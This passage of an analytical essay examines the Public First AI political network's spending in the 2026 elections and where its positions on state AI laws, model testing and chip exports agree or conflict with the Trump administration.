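The Texas Tribune connected the silence to polls showing that most voters are skeptical of AI and don't want data centers nearby. This explains Leading the Future's silence well but Public First's less well, because Public First should benefit from that skepticism if Stewart is right that safeguards are an 80/20 issue. More likely, the PAC's consultants thought Trump's approval would move more votes in a Republican primary than any position on AI.

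That was probably a sensible way to win, since a super PAC that wants allies in Congress doesn't need voters to know why it supports a candidate. But the approach did little to make AI a standard campaign topic, which Public First Action had said it wanted. It also makes primary wins by candidates like Maloy poor evidence for Stewart's claim about Republican voters.

### The $15 million project for Republicans

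Public First Action took a more open approach in July 2026, when it announced a $15 million project to support Republicans. It began with more than $7 million in advertising for Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida, and Representative Byron Donalds of Florida. This initial advertising cost about as much as Defending Our Values PAC spent supporting its eight candidates over the election cycle.

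The group planned to run more advertisements over the following month for a dozen Republicans who had backed bills to tighten control over semiconductors and other sensitive technology. Axios reported that the group would also support members who had worked to keep preemption out of the annual defense policy bill.

The project was only partly about winning seats. Hawley was not on the ballot in 2026, and the Cook Political Report rated Cotton's race solidly Republican. Advertising for Hawley and Cotton makes more sense as a way to reward them for what they have already done and to show other Republicans that the network will defend them if they do the same.

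Donalds is a strange choice for a group that presents itself as the answer to Leading the Future, because both sides of the fight over state AI laws were helping him. In February, Axios reported that Leading the Future was putting $5 million toward his campaign for governor of Florida. In July, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report carried by the local station WYSU, said the network had funded a PAC supporting him.

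There are two plausible explanations. A Republican can favor chip controls or protections for children and still want federal law to override state laws, so each network would agree with him on something. Both networks may also have wanted the goodwill of a politician who might soon govern a state where AI regulation was in dispute. Either way, when Public First calls a Republican "pro-safeguards," it means only that he supports at least one of the network's policies. He may still side with Leading the Future on preemption.

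### Spending on each party

Public First spent more than twice as much through its Democratic super PAC as through its Republican one. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) puts the Democratic committee's independent expenditures at $18.49 million as of December 1. The Republican committee spent $7.88 million, bringing the total to $26.37 million.

Spending on one race explains the gap. Citation Needed lists $13.2 million in support of Bores, who lost his June primary to Micah Lasher. Without that money, the Democratic committee's total falls to about $5.3 million, well below the Republican committee's. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the support for Bores at about $15 million, which would leave $3.5 million for everything else on the Democratic side.

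Bores's race was unusual because Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him. If Public First had let him lose without help, its promise to defend lawmakers who support safeguards would have meant little. No Republican faced an attack on that scale for supporting AI rules, so Public First never had to show whether it would make a similar effort for one.

The July project makes overall spending less lopsided, since its first $7 million would bring the total for Republicans to nearly $15 million. The comparison is incomplete because the nonprofit may also have paid for ads about Democrats that don't appear in the super PACs' filings.

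### The November results

Republicans did very badly overall in the election. The morning after, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. He judged that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Fortune found that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network had lost.

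Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, listed twelve competitive races with AI or crypto money that had been called by the morning after the election in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Only two of the eight Republicans supported by Defending Our Values PAC ran in those races. Ricketts kept his seat. Marques, a House candidate in Alabama, lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, although a new map favored Republicans and the PAC had spent $960,000 to help him through his primary. Of the Republicans in the July project, Cotton and Moody both won.

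Leading the Future also did badly. Its biggest general election spending was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. White counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money supporting Graham, and Stan counted $4.8 million.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." That is awkward for Stewart's half of the network, because the network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado who lost his seat to a Democrat. Evans is not among the candidates listed for Defending Our Values PAC, so the money must have come from another part of the network. Still, a Republican deciding whether to trust Public First might reasonably care that it helped Democrats take the seat.

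Bloomberg reported that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. If those 17 are the candidates its super PACs supported, eight were Republicans and nine were Democrats. Marques was one of the seven who lost, and Bores was another if the count includes primaries.

The $63 million is more than twice the super PACs' combined independent expenditures. Most of the difference is probably advertising by the nonprofit. When a group praises a senator's bill without asking anyone to vote for the senator, its spending usually doesn't count as an independent expenditure. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists no AI super PAC spending in Cotton's or Moody's race, even though Public First Action had announced advertising for both. The federal totals also exclude spending on candidates for state office, such as Donalds.

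Adding up what each committee spent counts transfers between them twice. Public First PAC had spent $4.43 million by the end of September, but nearly all of it went to the two party committees, and Transformer shows no independent expenditures from it. Totals also depend on the filing date, and those for Maloy rose from $880,000 to more than $950,000 and then to $998,739 as the PAC filed new reports.

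Public First's record of 10 wins out of 17 can't be judged by win rate alone, because a group can raise that rate by giving to candidates who don't need help. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed this effect in the record of Fairshake, which boasted of winning in 86 of 93 races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Public First backed candidates in close primaries, accepting a lower win rate for a better chance of changing the outcome.

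The November results also provide little evidence about whether the money worked. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analyzed federal filings in late October and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. A candidate like Marques could win a primary with the PAC's help and then lose in November for reasons unrelated to AI.

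Influence over policy doesn't depend only on who wins. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that the prospect of future spending makes lawmakers listen to an industry and fear angering it. That could affect Republicans who received no money from either network. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, was more skeptical, saying that AI groups mostly support people who already agree with them and that new members may have little power. If he is right, even a successful endorsement might not change many votes in Congress. A better test than the win rate would be to compare the preemption votes of Republicans Public First helped with those of similar Republicans it didn't help.

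## Where the case agrees and conflicts with the Trump administration

Stewart and the Trump administration both want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and both want the government to see the most powerful models before the public does. They disagree about state laws and chip sales. They may also disagree about whether safety measures should be mandatory, though Stewart has said less about that than many of his allies.

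### State laws

Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. They first proposed a ten-year moratorium in that summer's tax and spending bill, which the Senate rejected 99-1. In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he was considering trying again through the annual defense policy bill. The Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025), a press release from a group critical of large technology companies, reprinted a Punchbowl News report that credited the moratorium's defeat to Democrats, states' rights Republicans and social conservatives.

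The second attempt also failed, although Trump endorsed it on November 18. Florida governor Ron DeSantis called it "a subsidy to Big Tech" the same day, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*. Senator Josh Hawley and Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders also objected. Nearly three dozen state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders against preemption on November 25, the day Stewart and Carson announced Public First.

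Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so it relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" laws, and states that had them would lose part of their federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider overriding conflicting state rules with a national disclosure standard for AI models.

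Disclosure is central to the state laws that Public First defends, but the order directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to report information. The order's main example of a bad state law, however, was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it said could force models to give false answers. That objection has little to do with laws that require companies to publish their safety plans.

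### HB 286

Utah's HB 286 was a bill of that kind, and it never became law. Its amended text applied the main duties to developers that had at least $500 million in annual revenue and had used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model. These developers would have had to write, publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. The bill defined these as foreseeable risks that a model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covered models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

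Companies would also have needed a child safety plan if minors were likely to use their chatbot and it had at least a million monthly users. Before releasing a new model, a company would have had to publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It would have had 15 days to report a safety incident to the state's AI office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if a critical incident put lives at imminent risk. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, but it didn't set a safety standard for models or give Utah the power to block a release.

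The White House told Utah lawmakers in a one-sentence memo that the bill was "unfixable," according to a conservative op-ed in the Deseret News. BillTrack50 (2026), a site that tracks legislation, records that the bill died on March 6, less than seven weeks after it was introduced. The memo gave hesitant Republicans a strong reason to drop the bill, but it may not have been the only cause, since the state Senate's majority leader also had doubts.

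Stewart, who had urged legislators to pass HB 286, told the Deseret News in June that he was "disappointed" by the administration's move to prevent state regulation. The op-ed was much angrier, accusing the White House of breaking a promise to leave child safety laws alone and arguing that party loyalty "should go both ways."

The accusation is only partly right. The December order exempts child safety laws, but only from the preemption bill that the administration would recommend to Congress. The exemption doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the White House from lobbying against one. HB 286 also dealt with catastrophic risks, not just child safety. Still, the op-ed says David Sacks gave the same assurance himself. If the administration objected only to the catastrophic-risk provisions, it could have asked Utah to remove them and keep the rest.

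Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, made a more sympathetic criticism in Blaze Media's *The next fight over freedom will run through AI models* (2026). He agreed with Sacks that blue states shouldn't write "woke" ideology into AI models, but thought the administration was mistaking a disclosure bill for an attempt to do so. He also warned that if Washington set no rules, American companies would follow Europe's.

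Two weeks after the bill died, the administration published a general version of its objection. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, said states should not be allowed to regulate AI development. States could still enforce general laws, including those protecting children, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI. A federal law that followed these recommendations would override HB 286's catastrophic-risk provisions. The bill's child safety plans would be in doubt, because they applied specifically to AI developers.

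### Testing and the June 2026 order

Stewart was happier with the administration on testing. In the June interview, he said he was encouraged by recent executive actions seeking early federal access to new models. Trump had signed an order on the subject on June 2.

The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a program, including classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The developer and the government select those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

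Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks, who was no longer the White House AI czar, raised concerns. That account comes from *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, which called the final order "scaled-back." The law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reported that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of access instead of 30. But Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) described the May draft as nearly identical to the signed version, so it is unclear how much Sacks's intervention changed.

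The main difference between this program and mandatory testing is that, under the June order, a developer can refuse to let officials examine its model and release it anyway. A developer can also release a model that turns out to be dangerous, because the order doesn't authorize any licensing or approval requirement. The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify for the program.

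Humans First, a conservative group, organized the May letter in which Trump allies asked for mandatory testing and government approval. The signers included Steve Bannon, who worked in the first Trump White House, and the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser. They compared frontier AI to nuclear systems and aviation. Axios reported that even administration officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval.

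Voluntary access is still useful because the government can start without waiting for Congress, and companies have reasons to take part, including the results of classified tests they couldn't run themselves. But the program will probably be least effective with a developer that is careless about safety and in a hurry to release.

### Stewart's August op-ed

Stewart gave his fullest response to Trump's June order in the Washington Examiner on August 2. He began by citing a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. He praised the order for recognizing that leadership in AI is inseparable from national security. He also welcomed its instruction to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help states, local authorities and infrastructure operators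 get advanced AI tools. He called the voluntary framework for early access "the right foundation."

He asked that trusted operators of critical infrastructure, including banks, hospitals, electric utilities, telecommunications providers and broadband networks, get early access too. He argued that federal agencies can't defend the country alone because they depend on privately run networks. He said these operators shouldn't have to wait while hostile actors learn to use the next generation of AI. He wanted a clear process that included secure testing, protected sensitive information and kept CISA closely involved.

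This would be a small change. The order already lets the government and developers choose infrastructure operators as trusted partners, and another provision mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Stewart wanted a clear process for including such operators, and he emphasized telecommunications and broadband companies, which the order doesn't name. But more organizations would hold a powerful hacking tool before its release, and some of them have weak security. His conditions address that risk, but a small utility might struggle to meet them.

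Stewart also wanted a different kind of testing in June, to learn what threats a model poses, whereas his August op-ed called for defenders to use new models to find weaknesses in their own systems. A bank could do this successfully without learning whether the model was safe to release. The op-ed didn't mention mandatory testing, children or state AI laws, so it left out most of his disagreements with the administration.

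### China

The network has a harder time reconciling its position on chip sales with support for Trump. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, but not its more advanced Blackwell chips, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Public First wants tighter export controls, and Stewart's firm has lobbied on bills that would restrict chip sales. In July the network ran ads supporting Republicans who had backed such bills, which let it oppose the policy without attacking the president.

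Trump's position on cooperating with China has been less consistent. In May 2026 he said that he and Xi Jinping had discussed working together on AI guardrails, including for biological, nuclear and cyber risks. A commentary from the America First Policy Institute (2026), where Stewart used to chair the AI team, praised this as a major step. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. Days later Trump dismissed further cooperation on the grounds that the United States was ahead, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) treated this as a rejection despite the summit's progress. The reversal matters less to Stewart's network than chip sales, because the network's China agenda aims to keep technology away from Beijing.

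### The wider Republican split

Supporters of a single, light national standard include Trump, Scalise, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, and Building America's Future, a nonprofit that Elon Musk helps fund. In an advertisement, the nonprofit blamed "liberal states" for losing the AI race to China. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, argued more calmly in The Spokesman-Review that although he generally supports states' rights, Congress has authority over interstate commerce and should set clear national standards for AI.

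Opponents of that approach organized in March 2026, just after the White House published its framework. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* reported that the Alliance for a Better Future brought together the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Policy Alliance, American Principles Project and others. The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying, advertising and public education. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" while eliminating state protections.

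This coalition lets Republicans support safeguards without relying on Public First. That could matter because Anthropic, the network's largest known donor, was in a legal fight with the Pentagon by May. That month, the America First Policy Institute published an op-ed objecting to Big Tech having "the final say in national security."

Utah Republicans are divided too. The op-ed defending HB 286 quoted Governor Spencer Cox as saying, "However much you hate social media, you do not hate it enough." Maloy and Lyman disagreed over Trump's national AI strategy in a June debate, though their views on AI were otherwise fairly similar, according to KSL's *Utah congressional debate exposes GOP fractures over Trump's national AI strategy* (2026).

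### Bills that trade preemption for safety duties

The main federal proposals would take some power over AI from the states and give AI companies new duties in return. Public First says a federal law should override state laws only if it is stronger, so its support should depend on how demanding those duties are.

The White House framework would place few requirements on frontier developers. It recommends that Congress require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, along with features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. But it opposes creating any new federal body to regulate AI. On frontier models, it recommends only that national security agencies have enough expertise to understand the models' capabilities and plan for potential concerns, partly by consulting developers. It doesn't recommend that Congress make companies test their models or publish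 safety plans.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act goes further. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn (2026) writes that her draft would create a duty of care (a legal obligation to prevent foreseeable harm), ban companion chatbots for minors, and require regular bias evaluations of high-risk systems. She presents the bill as a way to carry out the White House framework, but the two conflict on copyright. Under the framework, Congress would let courts decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted work, while her bill would let people sue companies that do so without explicit consent.

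Groups close to Public First support this version of the trade. The bill's backers include Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Carson co-founded, and the AI Policy Network, which hired Stewart's lobbying firm. Public First Action also advertised the bill in Tennessee. Public First's network has therefore already promoted a single set of national rules, despite its long fight against preemption.

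The Great American AI Act is a harder test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the discussion draft on June 4. Akin Gump called it the most comprehensive bipartisan AI framework so far. It would preempt state laws on model development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described the draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

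The three-year expiration date would protect states from permanently losing their authority in exchange for weak federal rules. It would also give the industry a reason to negotiate again before then. But three years is a long time in AI, and the draft would suspend the kind of law that Public First has worked hardest to defend. By the network's standard, the draft is acceptable only if its federal duties are stronger than the state rules it replaces.

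### Trump's statements since September

On September 14, 2026, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Stewart doesn't publicly argue that AI would destroy humanity, so the remark didn't contradict him directly, but it didn't suggest much interest in new rules. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers passed safeguards.

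Trump instead chose a voluntary accord, which he signed on September 29 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls," an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman both signed, so the accord has the support of a major donor to each of the rival political networks.

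Like HB 286, the accord includes internal controls and outside assessment. But HB 286 would have required companies to publish their plans and report incidents to the state, with fines for violations. Under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. Some companies were already doing part of what they promised.

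The most useful part for Stewart is the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, because a Republican who wants mandatory audits can now cite a document Trump signed. Johnson, however, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

That day Trump also said he would "never stifle" the technology, and he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

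In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These statements are consistent if he accepts voluntary commitments and narrow rules but not a regulator with real power over AI companies. If so, he might sign a child safety bill, or even a law based on the accord, but would probably veto mandatory testing with government approval.

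### The new Congress

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they can't override a veto alone. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even if Democrats held the 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats that Hashim thought possible, and none of them defected, they would need 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. They would need four Republican senators just to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster.

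Republicans have broken with their leaders on AI before, most clearly when the Senate voted 99-1 to reject a moratorium on state AI laws. But rejecting a moratorium is much easier than overriding a president of their own party, and Republicans who oppose preemption don't necessarily support federal testing.

A bargain looks more likely than an override. Trump wants preemption, and a Democratic Congress has little reason to give it to him without getting something in return. In 2025, some moderate Democrats and several conservative Republicans said they were open to preempting state laws if a federal standard came first. Negotiators could attach a deal to the defense policy bill, which would be hard for Trump to veto. Stewart's network would then have to decide how strong the federal duties must be before it gives up the state laws it has been defending.
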